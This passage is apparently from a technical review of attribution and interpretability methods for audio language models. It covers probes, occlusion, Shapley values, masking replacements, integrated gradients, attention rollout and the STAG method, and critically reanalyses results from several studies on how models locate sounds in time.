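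These results show at which layer "dog" becomes the leading answer, but not when the evidence for it occurs in the recording. Yang and colleagues applied the lens to the prompt's last token, which can collect information from every audio token, so the results can't distinguish evidence at second 3 from evidence at second 12. They also blocked this token's attention to the audio, which lowered the scores in most cases, but they blocked the whole recording at once. To study timing, they would have to apply the lens at each audio token and find where in the clip "dog" becomes likely.

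### What training for timing changes

Some developers build timing into the model. In *Listening Between the Frames*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe TimeAudio, which extends the open model SALMONN with 20 vocabulary entries for writing whole seconds and tenths. It also adds a learned vector for the current time in the recording to the audio features. *Towards Fine-grained Temporal Perception* (2026) adds time coordinates in a similar way and then uses reinforcement learning to reward accurate times. A probe should easily find the current time in such audio features, since the developers put it there, but that wouldn't show whether the features also encode when an event such as a door slam happened.

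TimeAudio reached a mean IoU of 0.578 on a test of locating sounds in 10-second clips. SALMONN reached 0.519 after training on the same data without TimeAudio's special timing components. Training on this data also raised Qwen2-Audio from 0.205 to 0.517, so training examples seem to matter more than timing components.

Ma, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Semantics to Readout* whether such training changes the information about events in the audio tokens or the language model's ability to read it. They fine-tuned two models on 9,542 questions about the same collection of clips. Mean IoU rose from 0.371 to 0.682 for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 0.365 to 0.620 for Qwen2-Audio. Both starting scores are lower than the score of about 0.48 that a model would get by always answering with the whole clip, since the events cover almost half of each clip on average. The starting scores also depend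 on the set-up, as Wang and colleagues reported 0.205 for Qwen2-Audio without fine-tuning.

Ma and colleagues froze the encoder and the adapter, so the audio tokens entering the language model stayed the same. The stated times still became much more accurate, so those tokens must already have carried enough information. Jeong and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the language model frozen during timestamp training, and the stated times also improved greatly. Changing either side helps, so the original problem may be a poor fit between the two.

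To test this more directly, Ma and colleagues copied the hidden state of one audio token into a text prompt that asks the model to name a sound. They measured how much closer this brought the reply to the name of the event. Replies were closer to the name after fine-tuning, especially for hidden states from early and middle layers. They then combined hidden states from either the original or the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni with the later layers of the other. In layers 11 to 18, using the fine-tuned later layers raised the score by 0.050, while using the fine-tuned hidden states lowered it by 0.006.

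The result suggests that fine-tuning improves the model's access to information already in its hidden states rather than adding new information. The first layers are biased toward this conclusion because fine-tuning has had little opportunity to change the hidden states there, but the middle layers show the same pattern. However, the test only measures whether the model can name a sound, not whether it can say when the sound occurred.

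For timing, they trained linear probes on the audio tokens of both versions. One set of probes predicted whether a token lay inside the annotated event, and another whether it lay inside the interval that the model itself had stated. A control used only the token's position. The AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-Omni were:

| Interval to predict | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
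| Annotated event | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.512 |
| Model's stated interval | 0.505 | 0.633 | 0.509 and 0.516 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the original model already contained the timing of events, and that fine-tuning mainly connected this information to the answers. The first row is weak evidence for this. The probe doesn't receive the question, and the audio comes before the question, so identical hidden states can have opposite labels for different questions. In our clip, token 505 would count as inside the event for a question about the slam and outside it for one about the dog. The probe can learn only which tokens tend to belong to some annotated event, so its score stays low however much timing information the hidden states contain about each event.

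The second row has another possible explanation. The original model's stated intervals may have had little to do with the sound, which would make them hard to predict from any hidden states. If the intervals follow the sound after fine-tuning, they would be easier to predict even if the hidden states hadn't changed. Training a probe on the original model's hidden states to predict the fine-tuned model's intervals would distinguish the two explanations.

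Neither probe shows that the model uses the timing information in its hidden states, so Ma and colleagues also intervened in the fine-tuned model. One layer at a time, they cancelled the change that the layer makes to the audio tokens inside the stated interval. The effect was largest at layer 16, where this lowered the IoU by more than 0.05 in 39 of 100 examples, compared with 13 when they did the same to an equal number of random tokens.

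The model's stated times therefore depend on what happens at those tokens, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Cancelling the change for all audio tokens harmed only 32% of the examples, fewer than cancelling it only inside the interval did. Some of the damage may come from making one stretch of tokens inconsistent with the rest. The random tokens were also scattered, so their unchanged neighbours could still supply much of the same information. A continuous stretch of equal length elsewhere in the clip would be a fairer control.

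## Masking parts of the recording

Unlike a probe, masking can test whether an answer depends on a particular part of the recording. In the simplest version, occlusion, a researcher replaces one short window of sound, runs the model again and records how much the logit margin falls. This fall is the window's necessity score.

Repeating this for every window gives a curve over time. With half-second windows, our 30-second clip needs 61 runs, one for the full recording and one for each window. For the question "What happened after the dog barked?", the curve might stay near zero except between 20.0 and 20.5 seconds, where masking the slam lowers the margin by 3.5. Occlusion measures causal use directly and needs only the model's logits. Because the windows are in the waveform, it works even on DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose audio tokens don't correspond to particular moments. Gradient methods estimate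 similar effects with far fewer runs.

### When either of two sounds is enough

Occlusion misses evidence that occurs twice. Suppose a recording contains two barks and the question is whether there is a dog. The margin is 2 if the audio contains at least one bark and 0 if it contains none. Removing either bark leaves the other, so the margin stays at 2 and both barks score zero. On the curve, the answer then appears not to depend on the barking.

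Shapley values avoid this by testing each window in combination with others. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are windows, and the payoff *v*(*S*) is the margin when only the windows in the set *S* keep their original sound:

*φ*ⱼ = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of windows that leaves out window *j*, where |*S*| is the number of windows in the set and *n* is the total number of windows. The last bracket is the amount window *j* adds to the margin when it joins *S*. The first bracket weights that amount by the chance that exactly the windows in *S* come before *j* in a random order. With two barks, each bark adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.

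The same value can also mean something quite different:

| Sounds kept | Margin if either bark is enough | Margin if the answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 2 | 0 |
| Only the second | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Occlusion score of each** | 0 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of each** | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values give both barks credit in each case, but only occlusion distinguishes redundant sounds from sounds the model needs together. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

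*Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) lists the four conditions that make this division unique. The values must add up to the difference between the payoff for the full recording and the payoff for the fully masked one. Windows with identical effects must receive equal values, and a window with no effect must receive zero. When two payoffs are added together, each window's value must be the sum of its values for the separate payoffs. The first condition makes every Shapley value depend on how the model responds to a fully masked recording.

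An exact calculation requires every possible set of windows, which is over a million for 20 windows and about 10¹⁸ for 60. Researchers usually estimate the values from *K* random orders instead:

*φ*ⱼ ≈ (1/*K*) Σₖ [ *v*(windows before *j* in order *k*, plus *j*) − *v*(windows before *j* in order *k*) ]

Many programs run each order forwards and backwards. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse give exact values if windows interact only in pairs, as the two barks do. With three interchangeable barks, each should receive 2/3. But the order A, B, C gives all the credit to A and the reverse order gives it all to C, so the estimates are 1, 0 and 1. A single long bark that fills three windows can cause the same error. The three values add up to 2, so the estimate for a whole event can be accurate even when the estimates for its individual windows are wrong.

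### What to put in place of the sound

Researchers have to replace the masked part of the recording with some other input, and their choice can affect the model's answer. They usually use silence, including in causal tracing, which copies hidden states between runs.

Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, added five seconds of silence to written questions that require no audio. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on a set of school maths problems stayed at 79.15%, but 10.2% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With faint white noise instead of silence, 9.6% switched. Longer silences generally had larger effects. The baseline had no audio, so some of the effect may come from adding any audio tokens at all.

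Sound classifiers also respond to whatever replaces the masked audio. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) masked the whole spectrogram of 1,100 clips with zeros, with each frequency's average level, and with noise. For the zero-masked clips, one classifier gave "Silence" a confidence of 0.61 and "Music" 0.27. Its top answer was "Mains hum" for 857 clips when the mask was each frequency's average level, and "White noise" for 969 when the mask was noise.

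They then masked random parts of the clips. If masking only weakened the evidence, the classifier's output would move in a straight line from its output for the original clip towards its output for the fully masked clip. Instead, the part of the movement perpendicular to that line was on average 41% to 77% as long as the whole movement. Not all of this perpendicular movement is an artefact of the mask. In a clip of a dog and a bird, masking the dog should produce the output for a bird, which needn't lie on the line.

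The choice of replacement also changes how important the audio seems. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Omni on 200 questions that the original model got wrong without audio. The fine-tuned model scored 67% with the right recording, 27% with a recording from another question, 17% with silence and 12% with no audio input. The recording seems to add 40, 50 or 55 percentage points to accuracy, depending on the comparison. *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs* (2026) averages the accuracy with silence and with a mismatched recording, so that the result depends less on either replacement.

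Noise isn't a neutral alternative to silence. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) replaced the sound of videos with silence and with white noise. In one model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, both replacements could raise the logit of a word that the model had generated with the original sound. Under an occlusion score, the original sound would count as evidence against the word, although the increase may partly be a reaction to the replacement.

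Replacing an event with another real sound solves some of these problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Changes*, built 600 ten-second scenes and asked models which of two sounds was present. They replaced the correct sound either with the other option or with a different recording of the same kind of sound. Both edits covered the same interval and used the same fades at the edges. These are the percentages of answers that changed:

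| Edit | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Fun-Audio-Chat 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event replaced with the other option | 73.2 | 70.3 | 65.3 |
| Event replaced with the same kind of sound | 12.3 | 12.5 | 15.7 |
| Unrelated event removed | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Stretch of background replaced | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Event replaced with itself | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Whole recording silenced | 44.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

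The second row shows how much the answers vary when the recording changes but the correct answer doesn't, so not all of the 73.2% can be attributed to the change in the kind of sound. In trials where a model was right about both the original and the same-kind replacement, it also correctly identified the other option 74% to 82% of the time.

Silencing the whole recording changed 44% of answers, fewer than replacing one event did. A model that guesses between two options after hearing silence will repeat its original answer about half the time, so 44% is close to the most that silence could be expected to change. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the rest of the recording mattered less. The logit margin doesn't have this limit.

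However, the replacement test requires knowing where the event is and having a suitable sound to put there. It can confirm that a model uses a known event, but it's hard to use for finding which part of an unlabelled recording the model relies on.

### Window length, edges and overlapping sounds

A 0.1-second window covers only a quarter of our door slam. The model may recognize the slam from the rest, so all four windows that cover it can get low scores. A 10-second window from 12 to 22 seconds covers both the slam and part of the barking, so we can't tell from its score which one mattered. Computing Shapley values reduces the problem with short windows because it also involves masking neighbouring windows together, but it takes more runs.

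The number of runs and the choice of what replaces the masked audio both affect how stable a map is. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) tested a network that detects singing. They divided each 1.6-second excerpt into ten segments and found that results became stable only with at least 50,000 random maskings. Ten segments allow only 1,024 different masks, so running each mask once would have taken less computation and removed the sampling error. They then tried five replacements, including zeros, noise and average levels. In six of eight excerpts, no segment ranked among the three most important under all five replacements.

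A mask can also add events. Silencing half a second in the middle of the barking splits one bout into two, which could change the answer to "How many times does the dog start barking?" An abrupt cut can produce a click, and a silent gap in steady background noise may sound like a fault in the recording. Fades such as those used by Wang and colleagues soften the edges of the gap but don't hide it.

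Masking a window removes every sound in it. Audio Flamingo 3 described a goat in a recording that didn't contain one. *From Attention to Semantics* silenced the ten positions that had received the most attention when the model named the goat. The new description no longer mentioned a goat, but it also left out running water that was in the recording. This shows that both descriptions depended on some of the same audio, but not that the model had mistaken the water for a goat. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) instead masks either the speech or the background sounds. This can separate speech from background sounds, but not two sounds of the same kind.

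Masking can also test whether attention identifies important parts of a recording. *Escape the Language Prior* removed half of each recording and compared three ways of choosing which half. Its main model answered 70.7% of questions correctly with the most attended parts removed, 77.6% with random parts removed and 84.6% with the least attended parts removed. The most attended parts therefore mattered more than the others, but when the researchers removed only 5%, the gap between removing the most attended parts and removing random parts was 1.8 percentage points. The model's high accuracy with half the recording removed suggests that the evidence was often redundant or that the model could guess the answer.

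### Testing maps on sounds with known times

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) checked masking maps against annotated events. The classifiers had to detect the word "little" in speech, detect speech, music or dogs in everyday recordings, or count kick drums in a synthetic sequence. The researchers analysed 44 to 71 recordings per task, using only recordings that contained the event and had been classified correctly, though the second requirement was looser for the everyday recordings.

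They divided each recording into 100-millisecond segments and made about 3,000 masked copies. In each copy, they replaced roughly 20%, 30% or 40% of the sound with zeros or noise, in blocks of one, three or five segments. They recorded the classifier's score for each copy, then trained a small model to predict this score from the list of masked segments. The segments most useful for the prediction counted as the most important. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a segment inside the event ranks above one outside it.

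For the word "little", every method scored close to 1, so masking can locate an event almost perfectly when the classifier needs the whole event. In all five tasks, the best small model was a random forest, which can represent interactions between segments. Linear models did worse, as expected when evidence is redundant. But random forest importance scores have no sign, so they can't show whether a segment counted for or against the answer.

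Replacing the masked parts with noise worked better for drums, and replacing them with zeros worked better for the everyday recordings. The researchers also tested KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. It worked better when they dropped the requirement that the linear model reproduce the classifier's score for a fully masked recording, though the results are then no longer strictly Shapley values.

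An annotation shows where a sound is, but a classifier may use only part of that sound. For the drums, the best AUROC rose to almost 1 when the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, which contains most of its energy. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, so imprecise annotations can still be useful for comparing them.

A common alternative is to remove the segments that a map ranks highest and see how far the score drops. KernelSHAP was the best method for drums by this measure but the worst by AUROC. Bolaños and colleagues treat the disagreement as a weakness of the removal test, which is reasonable for these recordings because the correct answer depends on the event. But annotations can't show what a classifier uses when it relies on something else. For example, in their final experiment they added coughs to all the "happy" examples in a set of emotional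 speech and trained a classifier on it. The masking maps ranked the coughs highly, with an AUROC of 0.92. Comparing these maps with the happy-sounding words would have made a correct explanation look wrong.

### Dividing an answer between audio and text

Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, used Shapley values to estimate how much two models relied on music and how much on the wording of the question. They masked words as well as stretches of audio and measured changes in the logits of every token in the model's original answer. They then ignored the signs and added up the values for each kind of input:

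audio share = Σ |*φ*| over audio windows / Σ |*φ*| over audio windows and text tokens

Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, answered 44% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with an audio share of 0.23, while MU-LLaMA answered 30% correctly with an audio share of 0.50. Removing the example question from the prompt changed these results little. Qwen-Audio then answered 47% correctly with an audio share of 0.21, and MU-LLaMA answered 32% correctly with an audio share of 0.47. Morais and Fuentes conclude that balanced use of audio and text doesn't guarantee better answers.

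But an audio share of 0.50 doesn't necessarily mean that the model used audio and text equally. The researchers chose the length of the audio windows so that there were as many windows as text tokens. So if every Shapley value were random noise of the same size, the audio share would also be 0.50, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative noise from cancelling. MU-LLaMA's values were indeed spread throughout the recording, with negative values as strong as positive ones, and its accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

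Qwen-Audio's low audio share may understate its use of sound. When asked which sound effect occurs in one piece, it repeated the wording of the question and named a bell. The repeated words depend mainly on text, and only "bell" requires the recording. For that word, the model's positive values were high where the bell rang, although a piano note also scored highly. Morais and Fuentes found a similar match in other questions about a single sound, but they had only 13 such questions. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe the music, its audio share rose to 0.73 (printed as "0.73%" in the paper, probably by mistake), so the share depends on the task as well as the model.

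Because the number of windows is tied to the number of text tokens, a longer question also gives shorter windows. A 10-second clip with 100 text tokens has windows of 100 milliseconds, too short to contain many musical events. Morais and Fuentes consider the best window length and a neutral replacement open problems.

### TRACE

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied Shapley values to timing on a much larger scale. They built 1,000 ten-second scenes by placing short recorded sounds (usually three) over brown noise, a low rumble. They chose sounds that often occur together in real recordings. Each scene has four yes-or-no questions, one about a sound that is present, one about a plausible sound that is absent, one about order or overlap, and one about how many times a sound occurs.

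Another 3,000 altered scenes have one question each, which brings the total to 7,000 items. In 2,302 of the altered scenes, the changes shouldn't affect the answer, such as a different background or a different loudness. In the other 698, the researchers removed an event, reversed the order of two events or changed how often a sound occurs.

The audio for each item was divided into 20 half-second windows, and masked windows were replaced with zeros. Each model was run 200 times per item to estimate the Shapley values of the yes–no margin. Going through the windows in one order, forwards and then backwards, takes 41 runs, so 200 runs cover between four and five orders.

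They compared the resulting map with the target, meaning the events that the question is about. Attribution mass is the target's share of all attribution, and the density ratio adjusts it for the target's length:

mass = Σ |*φ*ₜ| over target windows / Σ |*φ*ₜ| over all windows

density ratio = mass / (target's share of the recording)

If a bark lasts 2 of the 10 seconds and receives 0.3 of the attribution, its density ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. In the paper, an answer counts as "grounded" if the ratio is above 1.

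| Model | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Presence (%) | Ordering (%) | Counting (%) | Grounded, all answers (%) | Grounded, wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 55.0 | 73.5 | 31.2 | 42.0 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 63.0 | 69.8 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 67.8 | 74.5 | 63.5 | 58.5 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.3 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
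| Qwen3-Omni | 78.4 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 92.9 | 72.4 | 72.5 |

The accuracy columns cover the unaltered scenes. Average target mass varied only from 0.259 to 0.306, while accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 78.4%. Within each model, answers with more attribution on the target were somewhat more likely to be correct. An increase of 0.1 in target mass multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.06 to 1.34.

When an alteration changed the right answer, no model changed its own answer to match in more than half of cases. Qwen3-Omni did so in 45.9% and Audio Flamingo Next in 22.8%. The models also changed 9.3% to 20.1% of their answers when the right answer stayed the same, so some of the correct changes may have been luck.

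About two thirds or more of each model's wrong answers were grounded, so the researchers conclude that models find the evidence and then misinterpret it.

### Do models find the evidence and then misread it?

A random map would often count as grounded. Suppose the target fills 4 of the 20 windows and each window's attribution is drawn at random from the same distribution. The expected density ratio is then 1, so the map can easily pass the threshold by chance. It passes 46% of the time if the attribution sizes follow an exponential distribution, but only 20% of the time if all the attribution falls on one random window. The observed rates of 66.6% to 72.5% are clearly higher, but far less impressive than they would be if random maps almost never passed.

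Morais and colleagues limit their claims to averages over thousands of items, because four or five orders can't give a reliable map for a single item. They add that estimation errors would move the share of grounded answers closer to one half, so the true share may be higher than the reported one. However, the reported share still depends on classifying each map separately, and using more orders would not make the threshold stricter.

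A model could also pass without identifying which event the question is about. Silencing any bark, slam or bell changes the recording more than silencing brown noise, so a map that responds to every event would also give extra attribution to the target. In the scenes with reversed order, the time outside all events made up 47.7% of the recording but received 27.6% to 34.3% of the attribution. The events as a group therefore had a density ratio of about 1.26 to 1.38, which was already above the threshold.

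Comparing the target with the other events is more informative. When events overlapped, the other events received 0.427 to 0.472 of the attribution and the target received 0.323 to 0.396. These figures aren't adjusted for duration, so the other events may have received more because they lasted longer. Because each unaltered scene has four questions, the researchers could also check whether the attribution map changes with the question, as Shin did for attention.

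Many wrong answers may come from a bias towards "yes" or "no". Of the 2,000 ordering and counting questions about unaltered scenes, 1,368 have the answer "no". A model that always answered "no" would score 68.4% on them, while the paper uses 50% as its baseline. Only Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni beat 68.4% on ordering, and only Qwen3-Omni does on counting. Audio Flamingo Next's 31.2% on ordering is almost exactly what a model would score by always answering "yes". If it did always answer "yes", removing an event could still change its margin, and many of its wrong answers would count as grounded even though they didn't come from misreading the order.

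The direction of the attribution should help to distinguish a sound the model misread from one that had too little influence on its answer. The paper's appendix reports whether the target sound pushes the margin towards "yes" or "no". When the target was present, its net push towards "yes" was 0.420 of all attribution if the model answered correctly and 0.098 if it wrongly said "no". So even when the model was wrong, the target on average supported the right answer, but too weakly.

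The results for ordering questions fit misreading better. When the right answer was "yes", the net push was 0.166 in correct answers and −0.026 in wrong ones. But Shapley values add up to the margin for the full recording minus the margin for the fully masked one. Sorting items by the model's answer therefore partly sorts them by the sign of their attributions, so some reversal would appear even without misreading.

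The paper also reports that in 23.6% to 38.6% of all cases, the target received enough attribution but mostly supported the wrong answer. These figures are hard to interpret because a positive attribution value means support for the model's answer in the main text but support for "yes" in the appendix.

Deleting whole sounds distinguishes between the possible failures better than masking windows, because it leaves the other sounds intact. In *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) mixed two or three recorded sounds, asked eight models whether a particular one was present, and then removed the sounds one at a time. In one mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni correctly reported the door with a margin of 3.63. The margin was still 2.87 without the door but fell to 0.88 when the footsteps were removed instead, so the model was more confident that the door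 was present when it heard only the footsteps than when it heard only the door.

Such reversals, in which the recording without the queried sound scored at least as high as one that contained it, occurred in only 6.3% of 18,911 correct answers. The rate was similar after the researchers matched the loudness of the recordings. It rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the queried sound went from 5 decibels louder than the other sounds to 5 decibels quieter.

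In 27.3% of cases, the models still answered "yes" after the queried sound was removed. In about four fifths of these, the margin was lower than for every version that contained the sound, but not below zero. In those cases, the models did not fail to find the sound or misinterpret it. They ranked the versions correctly but needed a different threshold between "yes" and "no".

These results cover only questions about presence that the models initially answered correctly. Together with the replacement experiment by Wang and colleagues, they suggest that models can usually tell which sound a simple question is about. In TRACE, Audio Flamingo Next, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni are clearly worse at ordering and counting than at presence, but an attribution map that highlights the right events can't explain why. For "Does the dog bark before the door slams?", the target includes both sounds,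 and the map can look the same whether the model confused their order, failed to recognize one of them, or ignored the order and answered "yes" by default.

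## Linking each generated word to a stretch of sound

Each word in a caption such as "A dog barks and then a door slams" needs its own attribution map, because in our clip "barks" should depend on seconds 10 to 15 and "slams" on second 20. Researchers usually score each word by teacher forcing. They feed the finished caption back to the model and read each word's logit or log-probability, given the recording and the words before it.

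Masking works with these scores, and each masked run gives new scores for all the words at once, but masking is slow. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) used SPES, which sets random parts of the spectrogram to zero 20,000 times. With a model of 125 million parameters, mapping about three hours of English speech took 27 hours on one GPU. With 878 million parameters, it took 6 to 8 days, depending on the language.

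### Gradients

The gradient of a word's logit with respect to an audio token measures how much the logit would change if the token's vector changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all 750 audio tokens. Gradient saliency scores each token by the size of its gradient. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the token's vector.

Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, uses the hidden states of one layer. It averages the gradient over time to get a weight for each entry in the hidden state. It then scores each moment by the weighted sum of its entries and sets negative scores to zero.

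All of these methods measure sensitivity to small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a sound. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Suppose the logit of "slams" depends on the strength of the door slam in this way, and the slam has a strength of 2. The gradient is zero because making the slam slightly quieter doesn't change the logit, but removing the slam lowers the logit from 1 to 0.

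Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one:

IG(*j*) = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ [∂ℓ(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ⱼ] dα

Here ℓ is the word's logit, *x* is the sequence of audio tokens, *x*′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real recording. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the slam's strength of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the effect of removing the slam.

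Integrated gradients scores, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. They take 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while estimating Shapley values from a single random order of 750 tokens takes 751 runs of the model. The two methods can divide the credit differently. For example, if two sounds have strengths 1 and 3 and a word's logit equals the smaller strength, integrated gradients give all the credit to the weaker sound, while Shapley values give each sound half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

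Integrated gradients also need a baseline that represents missing sound. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a language model trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask is a natural baseline. The paper points out that models that write one token at a time have no equivalent and never learned to treat a vector of zeros as missing information. Audio tokens computed from silence are at least a real input, but the vectors between them and the tokens for a slam may not correspond to any sound. The same problem can arise in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to an encoder's hidden states instead of the waveform.

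### Following attention through the layers

An attention curve from one layer misses information that reached the word through other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace these indirect routes. It averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the results across layers:

*A*ₗ = 0.5 × attentionₗ + 0.5 × *I*

rollout = *A*_L × … × *A*₂ × *A*₁

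The identity matrix *I* represents the part of each hidden state that passes unchanged to the next layer. Suppose the last token gives 0.6 of its attention to the word "door" in layer 2, and "door" gives 0.5 of its attention to the slam in layer 1. This route adds (0.5 × 0.6) × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.075 to the slam's score, even if the last token never attends to the slam directly.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared the scores from rollout and from the last layer's raw attention with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. For a larger model that classifies film reviews, they compared both sets of scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09.

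In both of these models, tokens can attend in either direction. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a causal model, rollout favours early tokens unless researchers correct for how many tokens can attend to each one. Rollout also ignores the value vectors. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* points out that rollout gives the same map for every candidate word, because the model computes its attention before choosing a word. Rollout therefore can't show why the model wrote "slams" instead of "shuts".

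### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it highlights the sound a person would choose, and faithful if it highlights the sound the model used. Comparing a map with annotated events tests whether the map is plausible.

Deletion and insertion tests measure faithfulness. A deletion test checks whether the highlighted sound is necessary by removing parts of the recording, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measuring how quickly the word's probability falls. An insertion test checks whether the highlighted sound is sufficient by starting with a blank recording and adding the same parts back.

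A faithful map can disagree with the annotations if the model relies on the wrong sound, as with the classifier that Bolaños and colleagues trained to associate coughs with happy speech. A map copied from a separate sound event detector would match the annotations well, although it contains no information about the model. *GLIMPSE* (2025) similarly warns that comparing an image model's map with human attention can penalize the map for correctly following the model's hallucination.

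A low IoU can therefore mean that either the map or the model is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experimental test that separated these two causes from the side effects of altering the input, so they chose their method based on the formal conditions it satisfies.

Deletion and insertion tests can also be unfair to maps that give many parts similar scores. The tests use only the order of the scores, and a little noise can change that order when the scores are close. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives this as the reason its own method did worse on insertion tests.

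Papi and colleagues used a deletion test to compare SPES with cross-attention in speech recognition. The score, out of 100, is based on how much the word error rate rises as the test deletes the parts each method highlights. Cross-attention scored 41.2, SPES maps reduced to time alone scored 52.9, and full SPES maps over time and frequency scored 91.3. SPES has an advantage because it builds its maps by setting parts of the spectrogram to zero, just as the test does. But this can't easily explain the large difference between the two SPES scores. That difference suggests that much of the evidence for a word lies in particular frequencies.

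They also conclude that cross-attention captures about half of the relevant input, because its correlation with SPES maps was mostly between 0.49 and 0.63. But the share of variation that two maps have in common is the square of their correlation, which here is only 24% to 40%.

### STAG: maps over time and frequency

*What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) presents STAG, which was developed to explain captions of everyday sounds. STAG gives each word a map over time and frequency, which can separate sounds that overlap in time.

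To locate a generated word in time, STAG applies the logit lens to the last layer's hidden state at every audio token. It takes the word's logit at each token and sets negative values to zero, which gives a curve over time. There is some evidence that hidden states at audio positions can be decoded into words. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) recovered the word being spoken from the hidden states of models that continue speech, although the models' last layers shifted back from text to speech tokens.

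STAG's curve doesn't show what the model used, because the model discards its final hidden states at the audio tokens. The curve also depends only on the word, so if "dog" appears twice in a caption, both mentions get the same curve.

For the frequency part, STAG removes one of ten frequency bands from the whole recording and measures how far the word's probability falls. This does test causal use, but of a frequency band rather than a moment. Ten extra runs are enough for all the words in the caption. STAG then multiplies the two parts:

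map(*b*, *t*) = drop(*b*) × curve(*t*)

Suppose removing a low band lowers the probability of "slams" by 0.3 and removing a high band lowers it by 0.1. If the time curve is 2 during the barking and 8 during the slam, the low band scores 0.6 during the barking and 2.4 during the slam, and the high band scores 0.2 and 0.8. The ratio between the bands is the same at every moment, so the map can't show a siren rising from low to high. STAG then smooths the map over time and divides all the words' maps by a shared maximum, so words with little support, such as "the", stay faint.

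Cascone and colleagues compared STAG with ten other methods on captions from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. They matched sounds in the captions to annotated events and used an automatic threshold to turn each curve into intervals. AudioTime has 500 constructed clips, AudioGrounding 492 real recordings, TACoS 2,000 longer recordings and AudioSet-Strong 14,045 clips. These are the mean IoU scores for seven of the methods:

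| Method | AudioTime | AudioGrounding | TACoS | AudioSet-Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAG | 0.544 | 0.425 | 0.404 | 0.387 |
| TAM (logit lens, from image models) | 0.420 | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.231 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.337 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.172 | 0.096 | 0.060 | 0.066 |
| AttnLRP (divides the logit layer by layer) | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| Attention rollout | 0.033 | 0.062 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
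| Raw attention | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.023 |

The maps with the lowest scores may still highlight the right sounds. If a map's only peak falls within the barking but covers just 2 of its 125 tokens, the map's IoU is only 0.016.

Smoothing helps with this problem, and it is responsible for much of STAG's lead. When the researchers replaced a filter from TAM with smoothing, the AudioTime score rose from 0.425 to 0.519. Adding the frequency bands, along with a different way of reducing the map to time, had raised it only from 0.406 to 0.414. On the other datasets, smoothing accounted for slightly more than half of the total gain. The researchers apparently didn't apply the same smoothing to the other methods. The comparison also lacks a constant-guess baseline, such as marking the whole clip.

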